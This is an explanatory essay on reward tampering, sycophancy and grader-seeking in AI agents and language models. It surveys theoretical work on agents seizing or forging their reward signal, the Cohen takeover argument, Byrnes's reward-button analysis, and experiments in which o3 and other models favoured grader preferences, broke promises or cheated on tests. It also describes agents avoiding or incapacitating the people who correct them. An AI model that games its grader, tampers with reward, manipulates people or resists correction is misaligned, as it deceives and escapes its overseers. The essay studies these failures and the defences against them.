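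Sycophancy can also arise without human feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of an AI judge. When they told the judge to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when they told it to suppress them. They had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Placing a profile of the user just before the question led to a larger increase, about 7 points across 14 models, without any training. This makes it more plausible that memory contributed to the GPT-4o failure, though the researchers did not test ChatGPT's memory feature.

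### Whether people perceive it as flattery

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy has left out the people whom the models supposedly flatter. Researchers typically add "I think the answer is X" to a question, or ask "Are you sure?", and count how often the model gives way. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the answers sycophantic. Without such a measure, they argue, researchers should use a more modest term such as "agreeableness bias". Bhattacharjee and colleagues meet part of this objection by distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate agreement, but they still use a language model to judge the answers.

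Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT to study what users say about sycophancy. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, or by asking another chatbot the same question. Many found the praise irritating, and one compared the effect on their health anxiety to being stuck in a loop. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation on purpose and valued it. Noshin and colleagues therefore think removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

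People who post about sycophancy on Reddit are no more typical than people who click thumbs, but their posts show why a click is hard to interpret. A lonely user who wanted comfort and got it may sincerely press thumbs-up. That click shows that the answer was comforting, but not whether a month of such answers would do the user any good.

### From clicks to longer-term measures

In its first account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Meta had already chosen hearts partly with long-term satisfaction in mind. Among new users of its assistant, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down with lower odds. These are correlations,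 so they don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's answers.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that retention is the wrong target when people bring a chatbot their personal problems, because the best outcome may be that they need it less. They want companies to offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, and suggest measuring whether people later regret a decision or make progress towards their goals, for example. Those measurements would require asking people again weeks later, and it would be hard to tell which of a hundred answers had helped. Much of the reason developers like clicks is that each one arrives within seconds and applies to a single answer.

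## Taking over the signal, and whether a trained agent would want to

The simplest way for an agent to gain reward is to bypass the person. A chatbot that flatters its users still needs them to click, but the robot in Everitt and Hutter's example presses its own reward button by banging its head against a wall. It doesn't have to fool or threaten anyone, and the person's opinion of its work no longer affects its reward.

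The robot is hypothetical, but the situation is easy to build in software. *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid with one special tile. An agent that visits the tile can alter its own sensors so that every reward reads as about 10^16, far more than it could earn by following the rules. An agent gains much less by taking over a thumbs-up button, because each press is worth at most 1. A robot that earns a thumbs-up for 80% of its honest work can gain only 0.2 per step by pressing its own button. The cap weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, since by Theorem 21 no history is better for the agent than an unbroken run of forged 1s.

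Researchers use *wireheading* to mean interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. Designers can rewrite a bad rule that a robot exploits, but a better rule won't stop a robot from setting its own reward. To prevent that, they have to keep the signal out of its control.

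A simple robot might stumble on a way to control its signal, but a more capable agent might go looking for one.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take over its reward signal. Its thought experiment sets aside the difficulty of judging outcomes. As Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

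The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are the same, so no amount of past data can show which one determines the reward.

The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, an agent that maximises reward has a reason to control what the camera sees, regardless of how that affects the world.

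The same test works in a house with a remote control:

| What happens | Prediction if reward follows a clean house | Prediction if reward follows the signal | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| House clean, owner presses thumbs-up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House dirty, owner presses thumbs-down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House dirty, robot presses thumbs-up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No experiment could refute the signal hypothesis, because the robot would have to receive a reward that differed from the signal that reached it, and the reward is that signal. The robot can refute each intermediate hypothesis, such as that reward follows the owner's thumb on the button, by interfering further along the chain.

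The robot learns from the test what produces reward, but not that reward is worth having. An agent that treated presses as evidence of its owner's wishes, and could recognise that a forged press is not evidence, would learn nothing about those wishes from the test. The argument therefore applies to agents that take every signal at face value, which Everitt and Hutter thought was difficult to avoid.

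### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first four lead to an agent that runs the test and then pursues the signal. The other two are about whether it could seize and keep the signal.

1. *A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.* The objection is that an agent may earn a lot of reward without ever considering where reward comes from, as a chess program can by just trying to win at chess.
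2. *It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.* This can fail, because Cohen helped to design an agent for which it does. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that values each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible hypotheses. One of those hypotheses is that reward depends on satisfied operators, in which case tampering would earn little, so the agent never tries it. Cohen thinks that training an agent to stay close to human behaviour might have a similar effect.
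3. *It does not dismiss the signal hypothesis from the start.* A chess program probably would, since "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that involves the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. Cohen replies that an agent with a job in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity.
4. *The test is cheap.* It is expensive for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, and pointless for one that has stopped learning.
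5. *If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the signal, then an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.* Cohen has proposed sealing the AI and its operator in a box together for each training episode, which might provide such an argument. He expects few developers to go to the trouble.
6. *A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents.* Other AI agents might help people guard the signal. Cohen answers that if the guards also maximise reward, the more advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse.

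How cheap the test has to be depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the test takes one unrewarded step. If the signal hypothesis is right, the robot then receives a 1 at every remaining step, and if not, it returns to honest work. For a robot that adds up its next N rewards, the test is worthwhile when it gives the signal hypothesis a probability above

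4 / (N − 1)

With N at 5, the test never pays. The threshold is 44% for 10 rewards, 8% for 50 and 0.8% for 500.

This calculation leaves out punishment. Cohen expects an agent that cannot resist shutdown to leave the signal alone, because obvious tampering would soon get it shut down and end its rewards. Good behaviour from such an agent is therefore little evidence against his argument. This makes the argument hard to test before an agent is dangerous.

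One of Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent some slips of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. But the agent also has to receive that message as a signal, so it can suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless that signal is on. This hypothesis is more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether designers could make it complicated enough for the agent to ignore.

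In his essay, Cohen considers a future in which at least ten groups run dangerously advanced agents without trying to avoid these assumptions. He gives a 10% chance that every one of those agents breaks at least one assumption, a figure he calls deliberately optimistic. That leaves a 90% chance that at least one agent meets them all, which is enough for the catastrophe he fears. He is less sure about a typical agent. For example, he gives a 40% chance that at least 40% of such agents would fail to weigh the value of learning as he assumes.

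### Training an agent to want the press

Cohen's argument starts with an agent that already pursues reward. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether training could produce an agent that wants people to press a button. He considers a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain. It learns a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns to judge how good each situation is. In this debate, an agent "wants" whatever it plans to bring about.

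Byrnes thinks that such an agent would come to want button presses much as people become addicted to a drug after trying it a few times, under certain conditions:

- The agent has received some presses. It isn't enough to tell it that the button exists.
- It can see the press, perhaps on a video feed, so that a recognisable event comes just before each reward.
- Its other drives, such as curiosity, are much weaker or switched off.
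- It already understands the world well, and people have a record of pressing the button when they said they would.

A few presses should be enough for the agent to plan how to get more, just as someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, including the booking and the bus route. People can describe each task in words and promise a press for completing it, so the presses don't have to teach the agent its tasks. Turing had a similar plan for his child machine.

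Byrnes claims that an agent like this could do a lot of useful work. In his example, a person gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the person waits a year before pressing, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand. The person doesn't need to understand how the AI makes the money.

Delaying the button press by a year works only if the agent is patient. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a press a year away is worth about 2.6% of an immediate one. Patient agents also have the strongest incentive to tamper, so the patience needed for the audit makes the button harder to protect.

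Byrnes calls the idea a terrible plan, but analyses it because people will be tempted to try it. The agent is useful only until it can seize the button or manipulate people into pressing it. He is unsure what would happen then, but the agent might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. Whatever it does, its goals would conflict with human control, because people who are free to act could destroy the buttons.

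Before that point, people could ask the agent for a better way to align AI and promise to press the reward button if they like the answer. Byrnes warns that the agent might produce a plan that is convincing but wrong, or find it easier to seize the button than to solve the problem. Having two copies argue against each other might expose bad plans, but both copies would gain from seizing the buttons.

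Unlike the agent in Cohen's argument, this agent wants the button press itself rather than the reward signal it sends. Byrnes compares this to wanting food when hungry, not whatever reward the brain produces on eating. The difference matters for security because encryption can stop a robot from forging the signal, but not from taking the vinyl records hostage to make its owner press the button.

Byrnes also describes a version in which the button is hidden. The AI sends an email, the designers pause it while they read and score the email, and the reward arrives the moment it resumes. It never sees anyone press a button or frown, so it should come to find sending a good email satisfying in itself. He doesn't think this plan is good either. The designers can score only what they notice, so he expects the AI to value *seeming* to do the task, and to try to avoid getting caught rather than avoid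 harm. He also expects it to look for ways to escape its restrictions and gain power, whatever its exact goal.

### Bostrom's reward tokens

People who control something an agent wants can try to make stealing it unattractive. Byrnes quotes a proposal from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the reward is a supply of secret number sequences, or tokens. The AI's creators generate the tokens before building it and design it to value them. A robot can't produce a token by banging its head, and if it tries to take the remaining tokens, the operators can quickly destroy them.

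Bostrom also limits how much the AI has to gain. The first token provides 99% of the maximum utility, the second provides 99% of what is left, and so on. He claims that the AI will always cooperate if it believes that cooperating keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1% and that defecting would raise it to at least 2%.

Cooperation is worth more to the AI than defection, but the guaranteed margin is small. Let the maximum utility be 1, and suppose that losing the next token ends the supply. Cooperation gives the AI more than a 99% chance of a token worth 0.99, so it is worth more than 0.9801 even if no other tokens follow. Defection is worth at most 0.98, even if the AI would then get every token.

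Bostrom's first objection is that the AI may not trust its operators. They might change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that it has done its part, or become unable to deliver. If the AI assigns a 3% chance to any of these happening, cooperation is worth at most 0.97. Defection with a 2% risk is worth at least 0.9702, so the AI defects.

He also objects that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the results are good for them. An owner who can't see behind the sofa would give out tokens by mistake, just as they would give a thumbs-up by mistake.

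Byrnes adds that the proposal is dated, because researchers no longer expect to be able to simply give an AI a final goal. He thinks his own training method could make an AI want tokens, but that the tokens would be only slightly safer than a button on the wall.

### Reward that does not become the goal

Training might also leave an agent with no interest in the button. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it wants. One commenter on Byrnes's essay summarises the argument with an example in which a person presses the reward button right after an agent puts trash in a trash can. The reward strengthens the thoughts about trash and the actions that led to it, and in time the agent values putting trash away. If it then gets a chance to press the button itself,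 it declines, because the reward would change its values and it would stop caring about trash.

An interviewer on Hear This Idea compares training by reward to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps choosing the dog that does best at a task, later generations will do it well without knowing about the selection or wanting to be selected.

Even if Turner is right, the agent may not learn the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a cleaning robot might come to want its owner in the room, because it never received a thumbs-up when the owner was out.

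Byrnes thinks that he and Turner are both right. He reads Turner as denying that every trained agent must want button presses, while Byrnes claims that designers can produce an agent that wants them if they choose to. Byrnes and Turner also have different algorithms in mind. Turner was probably thinking of methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a model of the world. COACH, which never predicts presses, is one such method. Byrnes and Cohen describe something closer to an agent that plans using hypotheses about what earns a thumbs-up.

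Cohen thinks Turner's argument fails for highly capable agents. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the score to work out what counts as success and then pursue that, which Cohen considers the same as deliberately pursuing reward. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere too. People don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems, but Cohen thinks they are a poor guide to what such an agent would do, because they have many innate desires that they didn't learn from reward.

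The video games show that some tasks require an agent to learn from its score. They are weaker evidence that the agent would prefer a forged score to a real win, since a person who watches the scoreboard to learn the rules of an unfamiliar sport may still want to win the match.

Other commenters on Byrnes's essay doubt that a desire for presses would last as an agent became more capable. One points out that people with addictions often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one. An AI might likewise treat the desire as foreign and remove it, or pursue a mental state like the one a press produces. Byrnes answers that people resist addiction because they want other things, and that his method would switch off the AI's other drives. If the AI started to want other red buttons pressed, it would soon find that those presses brought no reward. This correction works only if the AI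 keeps learning, and it would come too late if the AI had already done something irreversible.

Another commenter wonders whether the AI would also come to value things that usually lead to a button press, such as gaining knowledge. A third thinks a reward-seeking AI might be safer for a while than the alternatives, because it would have less reason to scheme for long-term goals. That commenter imagines an AI that cares only about reward within its current training episode, which would also make it less interested in seizing the signal.

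### What trained language models do

Language models now provide some evidence on whether training makes a system pursue its score. Developers often train them on tasks where an automatic *grader*, such as a program or another model, scores each attempt.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to OpenAI, as reinforcement learning went on, its o3 model and newer ones reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised, even though this training was meant only to improve their abilities. 钟 (2026) reports in a Chinese press article, *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, that in tests of alignment, the share of cases in which the model explicitly said that the situation looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

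A model can think about its grader without trying to please it. Its behaviour often can't show whether it is trying to, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intended act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

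The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred a certain feature, while users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The features were neutral matters of programming style, such as which of two standard ways to write a loop. Both copies then did the same tasks. If the copy whose grader supposedly liked the feature used it in 70% of its programs and the other copy used it in 30%, the 40-point difference would measure how far the model followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers.

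They applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. These versions often sided with the grader over users or developers, and the tendency grew as training went on. When the documents set users against developers, the difference stayed near zero, which suggests that training had not simply made the model more responsive to anyone in authority.

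The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, before and after training it to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33% to 86%.

The effect went beyond programming style. 钟 describes a model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because leftover data in its environment indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. In another test, the model first had to promise not to use a restricted tool that its task required. Whether late versions of o3 kept the promise depended heavily on what they believed the grader rewarded.

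These results are strong evidence that training can make a model act on its beliefs about a grader, but they don't show why it does so. It might value a high score for its own sake, or it might want the score to protect some other goal from further training. According to a forum post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, models of both kinds would think about reward equally often. A model that values the score itself has a lasting reason to take over the signal, while one protecting another goal has a reason only as long as the score helps protect that goal.

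A reader of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the study, tentatively suggests a more ordinary cause. Models learn from human writing that tasks resemble schoolwork, which gets graded, so they may associate tasks with graders. This might explain why gpt-oss-120b was already sensitive to graders before the extra training. It can't fully explain o3's behavior, because the tendency grew during reinforcement learning, though that training may have strengthened an existing association.

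A trained agent may also pursue the score only in situations that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible, so that cheating often earned reward. It learned to cheat and break rules on graded tasks. On safety tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do harmful things it otherwise refused to do.

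Rates of cheating vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated for a higher score at a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. A low rate does not show that a model is indifferent to its score, since the model may have judged that cheating would not work.

### From automatic graders to a person

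In the experiments with o3, satisfying the grader conflicted with satisfying the user. When an owner trains a robot with a remote control, the owner is both grader and user. A robot that had learned to please its grader would therefore try to please its owner, and would go wrong only where the owner's button presses differ from the owner's interests. We can't tell from the figures for o3 and gpt-oss-120b how often that would happen.

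People are also harder to predict than automatic graders. A program that checks answers applies the same rule every time, while a person gets tired, changes standards and sometimes misses things. This inconsistency might make it harder for a model to learn what the person rewards, but it also gives a capable model more to exploit, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a test closer to the case of a human grader. Each request opens with a paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Another model reads the tested model's private reasoning and records whether it mentions the claim, whether it treats the grader's wishes as a reason to comply, and whether it shows suspicion of a trick. Such a test has to track suspicion, since a model may refuse simply because it doesn't believe the claim.

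The language model results also bear on Byrnes's idea of hiding the button. A language model doesn't watch anyone award its score, but o3 still came to reason about how it was graded. According to 钟, it used words the researchers had not expected, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". An AI that has read about graders, experiments and reward buttons may infer that a button exists without seeing anyone press it.

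A model can infer that a button exists, or try to please the person who holds it, without trying to seize it. In the contrastive tests, models sided with the grader by choosing a programming style or breaking a promise, but the grader still decided the score. The results are therefore stronger evidence that training can make a model care what its grader rewards than that an advanced agent would replace the grader, as Cohen claims.

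## Replacing the raw signal with a learned reward function

To address the failure of human-supplied reward, Everitt and Hutter propose keeping the person but using the button presses, or richer data, to train a reward function. This function, which they call the *reward predictor*, computes the reward from the robot's own observations.

With human-supplied reward, the predictor only passes each press on:

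RP(o_t | r_t) = r_t

Here o_t is the robot's camera image and r_t is the button press. This predictor ignores the image, so it can't score a room nobody has rated. A predictor trained on a hundred presses in clean and dirty rooms can score an imagined picture of a clean hall, and most of the repairs depend on such scores.

The program also gives the robot more to tamper with, since it could now corrupt the training data, the predictor or its own camera. Human-supplied reward had removed the incentive to tape a picture of a clean floor over the camera, but the predictor restores it. Everitt and Hutter accept this because the owner can still correct the predictor. If the owner reports that the floor is dirty, the predictor learns to score the taped picture lower, and the robot has to clean or find another trick. This defence depends on how quickly the predictor learns, and it fails if the robot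 also controls the owner's reports. Everitt and Hutter add that a robot that made itself more intelligent would probably not do the same for its predictor, which would then be easier to outsmart.

### Scoring imagined futures with today's function

A learned reward function doesn't by itself stop a robot from seizing the signal. The robot must also stop maximising the numbers it will receive. Everitt and Hutter compare two goals:

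reward maximisation: γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

simulation optimisation: γ·R_t(h_1) + γ²·R_t(h_2) + γ³·R_t(h_3) + …

Here r_k is the number the robot receives at step k, whatever produced it. R_t is the current reward function, and h_k is the history of actions and observations up to step k. Under simulation optimisation, the robot predicts where a plan would lead and scores the result with R_t.

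Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function tonight so that it always returned 1, and then stop cleaning. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan would earn a return of 9, compared with 7.2 for continuing to clean at 0.8 per step. Under simulation optimisation, however, the robot evaluates the plan with today's reward function. If that function gives a neglected house 0.1 per step, the plan is worth only 0.9, so the robot keeps cleaning. It has no incentive to forge the reward signal or inflate its future reward function, because neither affects the sum it maximises. Its observations do affect that sum, so it could still gain by taping a picture of a clean house over its camera lens.

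In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea under its newer name, current-reward-function (current-RF) optimization. Their agent moved objects around a grid and was supposed to collect diamonds. It could also push a word that determined whether diamonds or rocks earned reward, and the grid had more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper with the word. It collected more reward than the current-RF agent but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

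The current-RF agent in this experiment learned one value estimate for rocks and another for diamonds, and used whichever matched the current word. It could do this, rather than simulate whole futures, because the designers knew both possible goals in advance. A neural network trained on an owner's feedback could represent far more goals than anyone could list.

### Planning around tomorrow's feedback

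The owner will keep giving feedback, so tomorrow's reward function will differ from today's. Everitt and Hutter describe three ways for the robot to score a plan despite this:

- *Stationary*: RP(h_k | the data so far)
- *Dynamic*: RP(h_k | the data so far and the data the plan would produce)
- *Counterfactual*: the average of RP(h_k | the data a default policy would have produced)

Suppose the robot considers giving its owner the approval drug and then neglecting the house. On the data so far, the predictor scores a neglected house 0.1, so the stationary score is 0.1. The drugged owner would praise everything, so a predictor retrained on that praise would give a dynamic score of 1. If the default policy is to stay in the charger, the sober owner would have kept complaining about dirt, so the counterfactual score is also 0.1. Only a robot that maximizes the dynamic score therefore has a reason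 to use the drug.

The dynamic method has an advantage. Suppose the robot has overheard that its owner hates noise at night, but the owner has never given feedback about noise. A stationary robot may vacuum at 3 a.m., because its current reward function doesn't penalise it, and stop only after a complaint has changed the function. A dynamic robot predicts the complaint and waits until morning.

A stationary robot is also inconsistent over time. On Monday it may carry the books to the attic because its current reward function gives a higher reward for empty shelves, and on Tuesday it may carry them back because more feedback has changed the function. A robot that foresees this has a reason to prevent Tuesday's feedback. Everitt and Hutter warn that it could incapacitate the people who give the feedback.

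They therefore recommend the stationary method only for an agent that plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions. This agent doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't protect its reward function from hackers or accidents. It may also build helper robots that keep pursuing the old goal after the owner has corrected the agent itself.

In the 2021 version of their later paper, Everitt and Hutter worked out what different agents would do in another grid with rocks and diamonds. The initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function.

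| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it receives | Makes both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both |
| Uses the current function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores future changes to it | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the correction as evidence of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
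| Uses the counterfactual function | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The last agent succeeds because it has already learned how the user makes corrections and because its default policy is to go to the user and stay there. With a less suitable default, the counterfactual method may produce little useful data. For example, a robot whose default is to sit in its charger never learns what the owner would say about a badly washed curtain. The robot may also ignore a real correction that the owner would not have made in the imagined world, and it must simulate that world and retrain the predictor on the result, in principle at every step.

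These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read the function, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.

### When the agent cannot steer what it learns

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) sets out two conditions for a learning process that an agent cannot exploit. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it learns on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its reward function only from facts that its actions cannot change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse holds if the range of possible environments is rich enough.

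Everitt and Hutter give an example of a process that an agent can rig. A robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question so that the answer will probably be "paperclips".

A made-up example shows why a robot would ask its supervisor a leading question. Suppose the supervisor is equally likely, in the robot's estimate, to want paperclips or pencils. Making paperclips for someone who wants them is worth 9, making pencils for someone who wants them is worth 5, and making the wrong product is worth nothing. A neutral question always gets a true answer, so its expected value is (9 + 5)/2 = 7. A leading question gets the answer "paperclips" from every supervisor who wants paperclips and from 80% of those who want pencils, so the robot will hear "paperclips" 90% of the time. If it treats every answer as true, it calculates the leading question's expected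 value as 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, which is more than 7, so it asks the leading question.

A robot that knows how the leading question works can correct for it with Bayes' rule. The answer "paperclips" raises the probability that the supervisor wants paperclips from 50% to only about 56%, and "pencils" lowers it to 0. The average over the two answers, weighted by how likely each is, is still 50%, so the robot can't expect to shift its belief in the convenient direction. The robot learns less from the leading question, so that question is now worth only 5 and the robot asks the neutral one.

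Everitt and Hutter call this design an *integrated Bayesian reward predictor*, because the agent uses one set of beliefs for both the world and its supervisor's wishes. Where the predictor is a separate program, they propose a corruption test, which allows the agent to follow only plans that leave the predictor's expected future belief equal to its present belief. For a predictor that takes answers at face value, the leading question would change that belief from 50% to an expected 90%, so the question fails the test. But the test can be too strict, because if the agent can foresee exactly what the predictor will learn, there may be no plan that passes.

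The Bayesian correction also depends on the 80% figure, which the robot can't learn from its supervisor's answers alone, so the designer has to supply a model of how people answer, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumption. A robot that can't steer what it learns may still have an incentive to learn faster. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

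### Checking one situation from another

An agent can also develop a habit of tampering without planning to influence the feedback. Suppose a stationary robot accidentally bangs the reward button on its head against the wall. If its training data are button presses, the predictor learns that this was good, and the next day's reward function leads the robot to do it again. Everitt and Hutter say that *decoupled feedback*, which gives the predictor information about situations other than the present one, can prevent such loops.

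Everitt and colleagues formalised this in their 2017 paper. An agent in state s receives a report R̂_s(s′) on the reward of some state s′, or a blank if nobody can report on s′ from s. With ordinary rewards, every report is about the agent's current state. Decoupled reports about other states might come from a person's careful evaluation of another situation, from stories, or from an expert whose choices show which outcomes are better.

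Their Theorem 19 assumes that at most q states are corrupt, that all reports from other states are correct, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can get reports on each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states.

If at most one state is corrupt, reports from three different states are enough to determine the true value. Suppose the robot wants to know the value of flooding the bathroom, and it can receive the owner's answer in the kitchen, the hall or the study. It receives 0 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and 1 in the study, where a faulty receiver turns every answer into a 1. The robot doesn't know which room has the fault, but it can work out that the value is 0, because a true value of 1 would mean that both the kitchen and the hall were corrupt.

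If the robot had reports from only the kitchen and the study, it couldn't tell which was right. With ordinary rewards, it would have to flood the bathroom to get any report, and the water might damage its receiver.

The proof has the agent wander at random until it has heard every possible report from every state. This gives an upper limit on the expected time of

4 · D · A^(2D) · S³

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the greatest expected time that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. With four rooms, four actions and a D of 3, the limit is about 3.1 million steps, or 36 days at one step a second. A robot that chose its route sensibly would need far less time.

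Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has zero long-run regret per step (Theorem 20). With ordinary rewards, the same kind of agent could do almost as badly as possible (Theorem 16).

The majority is reliable only if most reports are free of the same error. If each of the three rooms' reports had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. If a single fault had a 10% chance of making all three reports wrong, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time, no better than one report. An owner who wrongly believes bleach is good for wooden floors will give the same bad answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, but they think a different one is probably needed for irrational or mistaken people.

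### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied this separation to single actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from the rating. As in TAMER and COACH, the supervisor's approval already accounts for later consequences, so the agent does not add up future ratings.

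Suppose a robot cleans half the time and otherwise presses a hidden switch that adds 10 to the next rating. The owner rates cleaning 1 and pressing the switch 0.

| Action the robot takes | Action it asks about | Rating that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | Cleaning | 1 |
| Cleans | The switch | 0 |
| Presses the switch | Cleaning | 11 |
| Presses the switch | The switch | 10 |

An ordinary learner gets ratings only for the action it takes, so it receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing the switch, and it learns to press the switch. With decoupled approval, ratings average 6 for questions about cleaning and 5 for questions about the switch. Cleaning leads by 1, the same margin it would have if the ratings were accurate.

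Proposition 7 in the paper generalises the example. If tampering adds the same amount to the rating whatever the question, the average update to the agent's policy is the same as with honest ratings. The added amount cancels out because the action and the question are independent. The owner doesn't need to recognise the switch as tampering, which matters because nobody can foresee every way to tamper. But the result holds only on average, and an occasional bonus of 10 makes individual updates very noisy.

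Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms in *REALab*, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. It has no protected channel for rewards. In one task, the agent collects apples, and its feedback is stored as the distance between two movable blocks in the same room. If the agent pushes the block that moves with each new number, the error lasts only until the next number arrives, but pushing the reference block shifts every later reading by the same amount.

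In these experiments, standard reinforcement learning led to tampering, whereas the agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well. A program supplied the approval and always favoured the actions that led to the best long-term result. The experiments support the algorithm, but they don't show that people could give approval of that quality. A version based on Q-learning also has to correct for how often the agent asks about each action, or it can end up tampering.

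The guarantee no longer applies if tampering affects different questions differently. A remote control with only 1 and 0 can't add 10 to a rating, but tampering might turn every answer into a 1. In the cleaning example, cleaning would then average 1 and tampering 0.5, so the robot would still learn to clean. Persuasion could do more damage. Suppose that each time the robot tampers, it persuades the owner to answer the next question with 1 for tampering or 0 for cleaning. If the robot tampers on a share p of its steps, cleaning averages 1 − p and tampering averages p, so training moves the robot towards cleaning when p is below one half and towards more tampering when p is above it.

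### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind revisited the short-sightedness of this approach in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer scores each step by how promising it looks for the future, and training reinforces the step only for the reward and approval it receives at that moment, not for any later gains it makes possible.

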